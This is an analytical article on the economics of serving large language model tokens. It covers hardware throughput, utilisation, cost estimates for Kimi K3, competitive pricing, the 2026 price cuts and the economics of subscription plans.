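| 50 | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| 75 | 4,650 | $0.14 |
| 100 | 4,051 | $0.15 |
| 150 | 2,075 | $0.30 |
| 200 | 2,027 | $0.31 |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 tokens per second raises the cost by about half, and 150 tokens per second costs three times as much as 50. Going from 150 to 200 adds almost nothing. The curve has steps because the data cover only 15 server set-ups.

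A throughput figure also doesn't show how long customers wait for an answer to start. Quilici and colleagues consider a wait of more than 5 to 10 seconds borderline for live service. They describe a change to one serving program that raised output throughput by 141% on another model, while the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. An estimate based on such a throughput applies only to customers who would accept that wait.

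SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists 5,944 tokens per second for each B300 running Kimi K3 and 70 for each H200, an older Nvidia chip, when users get 52 tokens per second. At those rates, a million tokens cost $0.11 on the B300 and $4.85 on the H200. Much of this gap comes from software. Quilici and colleagues explain that Kimi K3 is a massive model that needs specially tuned code on the older chips, and that developers have not concentrated on writing it. The H200's result is also 70 tokens per second when users get 102, which suggests that it rests on only one usable measurement.

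DeepSeek R1, an older open-weight model, makes for a fairer comparison because developers have had longer to tune it for both generations. For requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, SemiAnalysis finds the following costs per million tokens for large owners:

| Tokens per second, each user | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
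| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

The GB200 chip costs 59% more per hour than the H100 but is still far cheaper per token. At the slowest of the three speeds, the GB200 system serves about 1,554 requests at once and the H100 system about 95. The saving from one chip generation to the next depends on how fast the customer wants the answer, so a claim of "20 times cheaper" could be accurate at one speed but not apply to a customer who is content with 54 tokens per second.

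Throughput on the same chip also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that the cost of serving the Chinese model GLM on a B200 fell by 53% within two months in the autumn of 2026, while on AMD's MI355X it rose by 7%. A throughput figure should therefore include its date.

### How request load changes the cost

Few public measurements show how low utilisation affects cost. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, a June 2026 study by the independent researcher Chitral Patil, has the most detailed ones. Patil rented a machine with two H100s for $13.96 an hour and ran three open-weight models on it, each at two levels of precision. He tested each of these six set-ups at seven average request rates, from 1 to 200 per second, making 42 runs. The requests arrived at random and had 512 input and 256 output tokens. Patil switched off caching across requests to isolate the effect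 of load.

Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that ran on both chips, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second and $0.87 when the machine was full. A smaller dense model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran on one of the chips at $6.98 an hour:

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Median wait for first token | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 s | $7.60 |
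| 5 | 20% | 0.04 s | $1.54 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.05 s | $0.79 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.11 s | $0.37 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.42 s | $0.32 |
| 100 | 100% | 2.6 s | $0.31 |

Across the six set-ups, the lightest load cost between 17.5 and 36.3 times as much per token as the heaviest.

Mixtral itself has very little effect on the $15.25 figure. At one request per second, the machine produces 256 output tokens per second, or 921,600 per hour. Dividing the hourly rent of $13.96 by that output gives $15.15 per million tokens. Any model on the same machine would cost about the same at that load. When traffic is light, you can estimate the cost per token without a benchmark by dividing the rent by the number of tokens customers request.

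The $15.25 figure also looks high because it counts only output tokens. Counting the 512 input tokens per request as well would lower it to $5.08, so comparing $15.25 with a cost per million total tokens, such as those from InferenceX, would create a threefold error from the counting method alone. The Llama figures also assume that somebody else pays for the second chip. They would double for a company that has to rent the whole machine.

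One request per second is about 2.6 million requests a month, and many companies that consider running their own model would have fewer. A seller with thousands of customers can combine their traffic, which is a large part of why buying tokens is often cheaper than producing them.

Full utilisation isn't a realistic target either. In the last row of the table, half the users wait more than 2.6 seconds for an answer to start. Patil also calculated the cost for an operator who promises that 99% of requests will start within 0.3 seconds and then produce at least 20 tokens per second. To keep that promise, the operator has to limit the load, which raises the cost 13% to 91% above its minimum, depending on the set-up. This is equivalent to running at 52% to 88% utilisation, even with steady demand all day.

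Real demand fluctuates. When Patil tested burstier request arrivals on one set-up, the cost changed by less than 1%, so the server can absorb fluctuations from one second to the next. But each run lasted only two minutes, too short to include quiet nights and weekends. A seller can avoid paying for idle chips at those times only by finding other work for them or renting fewer.

The effect is weaker on cheaper hardware. When Patil repeated the tests on A100s, an older chip, costs varied by a factor of 7 to 11 between light and heavy load. Adding chips that the traffic doesn't need also raises the cost per token. Mixtral cost 50% more on four A100s than on two, although both machines were fully loaded.

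Patil also warns about a common Nvidia monitoring tool, which reports the share of time a chip is doing anything at all. This figure can be close to 100% even when the chip is serving a single request, so an operator who enters it as utilisation could underestimate the cost by a factor of 20 or more.

### The Kimi K3 estimate, line by line

Wickham starts from an eight-chip server that costs $550,000, since Moonshot AI recommends at least eight chips of this class for the model. The monthly costs are:

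| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Loan for the server, three years at 8% | $17,000 |
| Space in a data centre | $3,750 |
| Power | $700 |
| Bandwidth | $600 |
| Smaller items | about $950 |
| Total | $23,000 |

Over a 30-day month this comes to $3.99 per GPU-hour, close to the $4 that Wickham gives as the rent for such a chip.

Wickham rounds the InferenceX result for 50 tokens per second per user down to 6,000 tokens per second per chip. Eight chips then process 48,000 tokens per second, or 124 billion a month. At 75% utilisation, 93 billion of these are paid work. Dividing $23,000 by 93 billion gives $0.25 per million tokens.

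The loan payment is correct, and it shows why the calculation should include financing. Dividing $550,000 by 36 months, without interest, gives only $15,300 a month. With a seven-year life, the same shortcut would leave out almost a quarter of the server's cost.

Some of the other inputs are more doubtful. Wickham mentions that the server might sell for $150,000 after three years but doesn't subtract this, which would lower the result to about $0.21. The estimate also leaves out staff costs, which would raise it. One server may also be too small to reach 6,000 tokens per second per chip. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.56 of the 2.3 terabytes available on eight B300s, and *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that sells access to the model, states that the smallest useful set-ups are bigger than the smallest possible ones.

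The result depends most on how busy the server is and how long it lasts. This table keeps Wickham's other figures and the 8% interest rate, and spreads the loan over the life of the server:

| Utilisation | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.85 | $1.36 | $1.15 |
| 25% | $0.74 | $0.54 | $0.46 |
| 50% | $0.37 | $0.27 | $0.23 |
| 75% | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.15 |
| 100% | $0.18 | $0.14 | $0.12 |

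Extending the server's life from three years to seven cuts the cost by 38%, while lowering utilisation from 75% to 10% multiplies it by 7.5. A company that needs 10 billion tokens a month would use 8% of the server's capacity and pay $2.30 per million tokens, which is more than any of the 21 sellers of Kimi K3 charges for Wickham's mix of tokens.

It is hard to say which lifetime is right. New chips produce tokens so much more cheaply that an old one could become worthless to a seller well before it breaks. So far this hasn't happened. Sarı finds that the median rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 over the two years to November 2026. The H100 rents for more than twice what SemiAnalysis thinks it costs a large owner, although the GB200 beats it by a factor of seven or more on DeepSeek R1. While chips are scarce, old ones still bring in money, and a lifetime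 of five or even seven years looks defensible. If supply catches up with demand, three years may be more accurate.

Wickham's figure for the cost of a chip-hour could also be too high or too low. At the same throughput and utilisation, a million tokens would cost $0.14 if a chip-hour cost $2.26, as it does for a large owner, and $0.67 at the late-November rent of $10.85.

### Whether the benchmark matches the mix being priced

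Wickham concludes from the gap between $0.25 and $1.13 that sellers have room for a healthy margin. But the $1.13 is for Wickham's coding mix of 20 input tokens per output token, while the 6,000 tokens per second come from a different mix.

The median request in the AgentX sessions has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, a ratio of 320 to 1, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*. In the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis chose the sessions, 99% of the input came from the cache. A server running this benchmark processes many more tokens per second than it could with Wickham's mix, because most of the tokens are cached input, which takes little computation.

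SemiAnalysis's results for Qwen3.5, another open-weight model, show how much this can matter. On B200 chips at 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.007 with the AgentX mix and $0.044, about six times as much, with 8,000 fresh input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens.

No such pair of results exists for Kimi K3 at Wickham's mix, but we can instead calculate what the benchmark's own mix would cost at Moonshot's list prices.

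Two details of the mix are uncertain. First, the ratio of median input to median output probably exaggerates the ratio of the totals, because a few very long answers add a lot of output. In runs with another model, the 90th percentile was about five times the median for output but only three times for input, so a ratio of 160 to 1 is also worth trying. Second, servers don't always find everything in the cache that they could. Quilici and colleagues report a rate of about 92% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s.

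| Input tokens per output token | Share of input cached | Price per million tokens | Price divided by $0.25 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Wickham's mix) | 95% | $1.13 | 4.6 |
| 160 | 92% | $0.61 | 2.5 |
| 160 | 99% | $0.42 | 1.7 |
| 320 | 92% | $0.56 | 2.3 |
| 320 | 99% | $0.37 | 1.5 |

Only the last four rows compare price and cost on the same basis. In those rows, the price is 1.5 to 2.5 times the cost, not 4.6 times. If Moonshot's three rates are roughly proportional to its costs, Wickham's own mix would cost between $0.46 and $0.75 per million tokens to generate.

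So Wickham's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. It would not hold at the late-November rent, because a cost of $0.67 is above all four matched prices.

The cost per token also depends on whether input tokens are counted. With 160 to 320 input tokens for each output token, $0.25 per million total tokens is the same cost as $40 to $80 per million output tokens. Both ways of counting are valid, but the $0.25 can't be meaningfully compared with Moonshot's $15 rate, which applies only to output tokens.

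### The cost of one more token

The formula gives an average over all the tokens that a machine processes. The marginal cost of serving one more customer, for Kimi K3 on B300s with the AgentX mix, is:

| Situation | What the extra tokens cost the seller | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The chips would be idle | Electricity | less than $0.01 |
| The seller has to add chips | Ownership or rent, at 75% utilisation | $0.14 to $0.67 |
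| The chips are full | Revenue from the customer turned away | $0.37 to $0.61 |

**Idle chips.** At Epoch AI's electricity price, Wickham's $700 a month buys a steady 11.5 kilowatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If each chip generates 6,000 tokens per second, a token takes 0.24 joules, and the electricity for a million tokens costs 0.6 cents. If each chip instead draws 2 kilowatts and the building adds 14%, a token takes 0.38 joules and a million cost 0.9 cents. The marginal cost is lower than these figures because a server that is switched on and waiting also uses power.

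Even at a fraction of a joule per token, an agent's energy use adds up because it processes so many tokens. The median AgentX request, with 142,000 tokens of mostly cached input, would use 34,000 to 54,000 joules, as much as a one-kilowatt microwave oven uses in 34 to 54 seconds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a single chatbot query below ten seconds of microwave use. Dividing the agent request's energy by its output tokens alone gives 77 to 122 joules per token. Energy per token is as sensitive as cost to the mix of cached input, uncached input and output, so a figure is of little use unless it specifies that mix.

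Newer chips need less energy for the same work. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system processes up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is the seller's own figure for the most favourable point of comparison. Costs fall by less, up to a factor of ten.

**Added chips.** The range in the table runs from a large owner's cost to the November rent, with Wickham's $0.25 in between. This is the right figure for costing a sustained increase in demand and for judging whether a price can last, but not for costing a single request.

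When a seller's chips are full, serving one customer means turning away another, who would have paid the $0.37 to $0.61 calculated above at Moonshot's rates. The seller could also rent out its B300s at $10.85 an hour and earn the equivalent of $0.50 per million tokens they can process, without finding any users for Kimi K3.

For much of 2026, sellers have been closer to this last situation than to the first. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on chips at cloud companies and a 40% rise in H100 rents. But a company's situation can change within a day. If its chips are fully used at three in the afternoon and half idle at three in the morning, an extra million tokens costs it around fifty cents in the afternoon and less than one cent at night.

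## Why the published price can differ from the cost

A seller's cost per token can change within a day, but its price list often stays the same for months. Prices also depend on what customers will pay and what rivals charge. Some of these factors push the price above cost, and others push it below.

### How a seller without rivals would set prices

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable prices for a seller with no competitors. Buyers differ in how many tasks they have and how much a good answer is worth to them, and the seller can't observe either. If answer quality follows a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each extra token improves an answer by less than the one before, everything about a buyer that matters for pricing can be summarized by a single number, θ, which is high for a buyer with many valuable tasks.

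The seller offers a menu of plans, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. The token price is the marginal cost times a markup:

m(θ) = θ / ( θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ) )

Here F(θ) is the share of buyers below θ and f(θ) is the density of buyers at θ. A cheap plan for small buyers would also tempt the larger ones, who make up the share 1 − F(θ). The seller therefore keeps token prices high on the small plans. Nobody is above the largest buyer, so that buyer pays marginal cost for tokens and the profit comes from the fee. The paper's worked example gives these results:

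| Buyer's θ | Token price / marginal cost | Upfront fee (model units) | Total payment / total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.03 | 7.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.1 |

Buyers below one third get no offer at all. Heavy users pay more in total but less per token.

In this model, every kind of token has the same markup, so a seller's relative prices match its relative costs. Real price lists don't always follow this rule. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol with the same input and output prices but half the price for cached tokens. Unless the cost of reading from the cache halved that week, the markup on cached tokens changed and the others didn't.

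Standard price lists for developers also have no upfront fee and charge large and small customers the same rate. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics interview, Smolin explains that sellers are choosing growth over short-term profit, since pricing at marginal cost maximises the total value that buyers and seller create. But a uniform rate can be set at any level, so it is not evidence that the price is close to cost. Large customers also negotiate. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), a later version of the paper, the best contract has the buyer commit to a budget and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost.

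### Prices above cost

A company that has spent several hundred million dollars training a model needs to charge more for each token than it costs to generate, to earn the money back. It can do so only while customers have no cheaper alternative that is just as good.

Training costs can be hard to recover through token sales, as Kimi K3 illustrates. Moonshot's rates exceed Wickham's estimated cost by $0.12 to $0.36 per million tokens with the token mix of the AgentX benchmark. At that margin, Moonshot would have to sell between 830 trillion and 2,500 trillion tokens to recover a training bill of $300 million. Thirteen companies that didn't have to pay for the training charge less than Moonshot for Wickham's coding mix.

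Readers can check whether a price includes training costs by comparing the developer's price with the prices of companies that only host the model. This comparison is usually impossible for a closed model.

**A lead in quality.** A seller whose model is clearly better can charge more until a competitor catches up. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later at $4 and $20, and by Woolf's account it was better than Fable 5.1. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after Astra, performed about as well, and cost a fifth as much for both input and output.

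If a price falls soon after an equally good competitor appears, the earlier price probably included a premium for quality. But a newer model can also be smaller and cheaper to run, so the price difference between Astra and Sol may not have been all profit.

The premium can be large until a competitor catches up. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both high prices and high usage. It interprets this to mean that the two companies keep pricing power for critical work, while cheap open models take the work where cost matters most.

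Low prices can include a premium too. On July 17, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) classed GPT-5.6 Luna, at $6 per million output tokens, as "commodity floor". Thirteen days later, OpenAI cut the price to $1.20.

**Scarce capacity.** When a seller's chips are fully used, a lower price would only attract customers it can't serve. The seller could raise the price until demand matches its capacity, but in 2026 several sellers rationed access instead. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes caps on five-hour sessions at peak times on Anthropic's subscriptions, and GitHub paused new self-service purchases of one of its business plans that spring. Tighter limits or paused sign-ups at an unchanged price are signs of a shortage.

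### Prices below cost

A company may accept losses on new customers if it expects them to stay. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of its coding agent, Codex. An offer that expires or is open only to new customers is a sign of this kind of pricing.

The strategy pays only if customers stay, and switching is easy. Woolf points out that programmers can often change models with a single setting.

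Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI gave deep discounts to the software company Replit, the training company DataCamp and a US bank. Large discounts don't necessarily mean a loss. If a list price is four times the cost, a customer who gets half off still pays twice the cost.

It is easier to tell that free tiers are priced below cost, because any cost exceeds zero. The loss is smallest during quiet hours, when the chips would otherwise be idle. Sellers limit the loss by capping free use and restricting which models free users can choose.

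### Different prices for the same model

Some discounts, such as those for batch jobs and cached input, reflect a difference in cost. Others depend only on who is buying. If a customer gets a lower rate without accepting a delay, a slower speed or any other change in the service, the discount doesn't reflect a lower cost of serving the tokens.

Negotiated contracts are mostly of this second kind. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, discounts on token prices under Anthropic's earlier business plans were typically 10% to 15%. In April 2026 Anthropic also offered subscribers up to 30% off extra usage bought in advance, in an email reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. Prepayment does have some value to the seller because it makes demand easier to plan for. Discounts in the largest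 contracts are usually private, so the published price is best treated as an upper limit on what big customers pay.

Fast modes and priority tiers are priced higher both because they cost more to provide and because customers in a hurry will pay more. SemiAnalysis' *The coding assistant breakdown* distinguishes fast modes, which promise a rough gain in speed, from priority tiers, which guarantee a specific level of performance, such as more than 50 tokens per second over 99% of the time.

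The comparison works only if the model is the same. OpenAI's fast GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a smaller model derived from GPT-5.3 and runs on a different company's chips, so its price can't be used to measure what speed costs.

### Inferring cost from the prices of open-weight models

Outsiders can't see a seller's costs, but they can see what many sellers charge for the same open-weight model. A company that wants to stay in business can't charge less than its serving cost for long. The lowest price that established sellers keep up is therefore an upper bound on what serving the model costs them. To find it:

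1. Collect the input, cached and output rates of every seller of one model.
2. Blend them with the same token mix as the cost estimate they will be compared with.
3. Remove promotions, sellers with very little traffic, and any that serve a compressed version.
4. Take the lowest price that several independent sellers have kept up for months.

Wickham's list of Kimi K3 prices from November 2026 shows how much the second step matters. The right-hand column uses the range of mixes that fits AgentX, the benchmark that the $0.25 estimate is based on.

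| Seller | Price per million, Wickham's mix | Price per million, benchmark mix |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | $0.59 | $0.16–0.20 |
| Sail Research | $0.62 | $0.14–0.18 |
| Makora | $0.70 | $0.16–0.21 |
| Fireworks | $0.79 | $0.26–0.42 |
| Moonshot and five others | $1.13 | $0.37–0.61 |
| AkashML | $1.81 | $1.24–1.28 |

On Wickham's mix, even the cheapest seller charges more than twice the estimated cost. On the benchmark mix, the three cheapest sellers charge less than $0.25. Either they lose money or their costs are lower than Wickham's. Lower costs are possible, since a large owner of the same chips would pay about $0.14. We can't tell which explanation is right. If we therefore exclude these three sellers, Fireworks' price gives a bound of $0.26 to $0.42, which is consistent with the estimate.

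AkashML is the most expensive seller in the table only because it gives no discount for cached input. With no cached input, it would charge $1.81 at Wickham's ratio of input to output, while Moonshot would charge $3.57.

The cluster at $1.13 seems to come from companies copying Moonshot's prices, so it is not evidence of a common cost. Five companies charge exactly Moonshot's three rates. Several others charge a fixed percentage of each rate, apart from rounding: Fireworks 70%, Phala 85%, DeepInfra 95% and Alibaba 115%. Companies with different chips and contracts would be unlikely to arrive at these figures from their own costs. They seem to have set their prices relative to Moonshot's.

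The bound can fail in three ways.

- **Subsidised sellers.** Wickham suspects that some of the cheapest providers are spending venture capital to attract customers. A low price from one young company is weak evidence, and the same price from several companies a year later would be much stronger.
- **Lower precision.** A seller can cut its costs by compressing the model, or even by substituting a smaller one. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) cites a study by Cai and colleagues on how to detect such substitution. For Kimi K3 there is less to gain from compression than usual, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up only about 4.5 bits each as published.
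- **Thin use.** A price at which hardly anyone buys may never have been tested at scale. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter, the source of Wickham's prices, handled just under 1% of the market for inference. With 21 sellers sharing the Kimi K3 traffic there, some may serve very little of it.

### What the bound implies for closed models

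OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't work out what the models should cost to serve relative to Kimi K3. But we can calculate how much more than Kimi K3 they could cost to serve before their list prices no longer covered the cost.

On the benchmark mix, Claude Opus 5.5 brings in $0.30 to $0.63 per million tokens. If Kimi K3 costs $0.25 to serve, Opus 5.5 could cost 1.2 to 2.5 times as much to serve before Anthropic lost money at list price. For Claude Fable 5.2 the range is 1.6 to 4.3 times, and for GPT-6.1 Sol it is 0.6 to 1.3 times. To avoid a loss, Sol might therefore have to cost less to serve than Kimi K3, unless OpenAI pays less for its chips than Wickham assumes.

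The real uncertainty is greater than these wide ranges suggest, because closed models may run on different hardware and at different speeds, and their tokenizers differ. We therefore can't infer from the similar prices of Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 that they cost about the same to serve.

### The price cuts of June to September 2026

In late June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and the small Luna model at $1 and $6. Both companies cut prices repeatedly over the next three months. The table follows Woolf's timeline and combines each set of rates into one price per million tokens, using Wickham's coding mix.

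| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $0.42 | $0.08 |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $2.12 | $1.50 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 follows Fable 5 | $3.76 | $3.08 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna follows GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.08 | $0.04 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol follows GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.50 | $0.75 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 follows Opus 5 | $1.88 | $1.32 |
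| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol follows GPT-6 Sol | $0.75 | $0.66 |

Sol became 69% cheaper and Luna 91% cheaper. In August, Anthropic also made the temporary launch price of its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 permanent. The savings depend on the mix of tokens used. Opus 5.5 is 30% cheaper than Opus 5 in the table, but Woolf estimates a saving of 40% to 60%, which is about right for agents that read a lot from the cache.

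**Cheaper serving.** OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to efficiency gains. OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level code that runs on its chips, which lowered serving costs by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI's forum notice, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, attributes this second gain to better speculative decoding.

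If the two gains multiply, they lower the cost by about 30%, far short of 80%. OpenAI also mentions better routing and models that work through a task more directly, which lowers the cost of the task but not of each token.

Efficiency also can't easily explain why the cuts were so different. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and the mid-range Terra by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged, although in its post it attributes these gains to work on the systems that serve GPT-5.6. If Luna's new price covers its serving cost and the gains lowered that cost by 30%, the June price was at least three and a half times the cost of serving Luna at the time. Either most of the cut came out of OpenAI's margin, or OpenAI was willing to sell Luna at a loss.

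The evidence that serving became cheaper is stronger for Opus 5.5. Woolf quotes Anthropic as saying that the model needs less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. A new model can be smaller or better designed, so a 30% to 60% saving is plausible. Chip rents rose during 2026, so cheaper chips don't explain any of these price cuts, at least for companies that rent at market rates.

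Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic can affect the published price. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol appeared on the same day, and a week later OpenAI lowered its cached rate to 5% of the input rate, the same share as Anthropic's. In June, 许's article *补贴→Token计费→降价！*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts to win business customers from Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly expected Anthropic to do the same and wanted to act first. That report came weeks before the announcement about efficiency, so OpenAI probably already wanted to cut prices by the time the savings were announced.

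**Open-weight competition.** Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which would explain why Luna got the largest cut. Woolf notes that Luna at its old price would have compared unfavorably with DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash had been available since April, when OpenAI had no small model to match it, and cost about two cents per million tokens on Wickham's mix.

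OpenAI's July price changes fit Smolin's theory only roughly. Smolin expects a seller facing open-source rivals to lower prices mainly for mid-range customers, who are the most tempted to leave, while high-value customers stay with the premium model. OpenAI kept its top price unchanged, but it made its deepest cut at the bottom of the range.

The Chinese companies can hold down prices despite their small revenue, because a credible alternative can limit what other companies charge even if few customers switch. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six of them together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but a company that charges very little can serve many tokens for little revenue.

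Cheaper serving could account for most of the Opus 5.5 price cut. It accounts for less than half of the Luna cut, and competition from DeepSeek is the most likely reason for the rest. It is harder to tell how much each cause contributed to the Sol cuts, because GPT-6 Sol was a new model and OpenAI hasn't published its serving cost.

### Subscriptions

Subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee and limit usage, so the price per token depends on how many tokens the customer uses. SemiAnalysis bought several plans in mid-2026, ran coding and agent tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, and priced the usage at list rates. *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (科技刀哥, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that a $200 ChatGPT plan yielded up to about $14,000 worth of tokens a month, and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000.

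By October the order had reversed. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, repeated the exercise for SemiAnalysis with newer models. Wickham gives the range as $2,000 to $10,000 for a $200 plan.

List price includes the seller's margin, so these amounts are not the seller's cost. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) wrongly presents list price as cost in its headline. The $14,000 is what a customer would have paid for the same tokens at list price.

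SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic breaks even on its $200 plan when a customer uses about 10% of the allowance, and OpenAI when a customer uses about 5.7%. Anthropic's full allowance would cost $8,000 at list price, so 10% of it would cost $800. If serving those tokens uses up the whole $200 fee, they cost Anthropic a quarter of list price. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a quarter. On that assumption, a fully used plan costs Anthropic about $2,000 and OpenAI about $3,500.

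The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed ratio of cost to list price. For Kimi K3, the estimated cost is 40% to 67% of Moonshot's list price. If the same ratio held for Anthropic, it would break even when customers used only 4% to 6% of their allowance. A plan's value at list prices also changes whenever those prices do. If a company halves its token prices, that value falls by half, even though customers can still use the same number of tokens.

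Ordinary customers can exceed these break-even points. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculated that 30 days of moderately heavy coding on two $100 plans would have cost $2,180 at list prices. If serving costs a quarter of the list price, the two companies together spent about $545 serving a customer who paid $200.

Flat plans can still make sense. Customers who use little pay for those who use a lot, and Megalaa and colleagues argue that the plans are effective marketing even though they are heavily subsidised. Agents are a problem for these plans because they can run day and night.

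#### Anthropic's limits on outside agents

On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run third-party agent tools, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source program that can run agents continuously. Subscribers could still use Claude with these tools, but they had to pay by the token. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, wrote that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools."

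Tangermann (2026), in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, treats the change as a sign that the era of nearly free AI is ending and that AI companies lose money on their tokens. The change is good evidence that heavy use of a flat plan was too expensive for Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic loses money at its list prices, because the company directed the same customers to token billing, which suggests that it was content to serve them at those rates. Cherny also said that capacity was limited, so heavy use may have been a problem partly because it reduced other customers' access.

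Anthropic later backed away from strict separation. In May it announced that outside tools could work with its plans again, but on a separate monthly credit. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that the credits would range from $20 to $200, with usage charged at full list rates from June 15. Anthropic paused the change that day, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that outside apps still drew on the ordinary subscription limits. Megalaa and colleagues think that OpenAI's generous usage limits have repeatedly forced Anthropic to withdraw planned restrictions, so a subsidy can continue even when the seller wants to end it.

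#### GitHub Copilot's move to metered billing

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, gives access to models from several companies. Until June 2026, its plans measured usage by the number of requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub (2026) wrote that it had absorbed much of the rising inference cost and that this pricing was "no longer sustainable".

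Since June 1, each plan has included credits equal to its price, such as $10 of credits on the $10 plan and $39 on the $39 plan. GitHub deducts usage from these credits at each model's list rate. Simple code completions remain free. Until the end of August, business customers got $30 of credits for $19 a month. Customers who had already paid for a year could keep the old system until their plan ran out.

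GitHub's loss may have been larger than Anthropic's would be for the same usage, because a company that resells another company's model pays the list price for tokens, minus any negotiated discount. A customer on a $10 plan who used Claude tokens worth $100 at list price could cost GitHub close to $100. The same usage on Anthropic's own plan would cost Anthropic about $25 if serving costs a quarter of list price.

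## Checking the estimate against company accounts

Outsiders produced both the $0.25 estimate for Kimi K3 and the quarter-of-list-price figure behind SemiAnalysis's break-even points. A seller's accounts are a good check on such figures because they show what the company spent. But companies rarely report how many tokens they sold, and many combine the cost of serving customers with that of training and research.

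To test an estimate against a set of accounts:

1. Take the revenue for a period and the narrowest reported cost that includes all the computing for serving.
2. Subtract the whole cost from revenue. As a share of revenue, the remainder is the lowest possible margin on serving, before costs such as staff.
3. Repeat with only part of the cost assigned to serving.
4. Multiply the price per million tokens by the share of revenue spent on serving, and compare the result with the hardware estimate.

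### DeepSeek's figures for one day in 2025

DeepSeek published its token counts in March 2025, which made the estimate unusually easy to check. The Decoder reports that in the 24 hours from noon on February 27, DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the day cost 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2, or $87,072.

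The revenue figure was theoretical. DeepSeek priced every token at the rates for its R1 model, which Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists:

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

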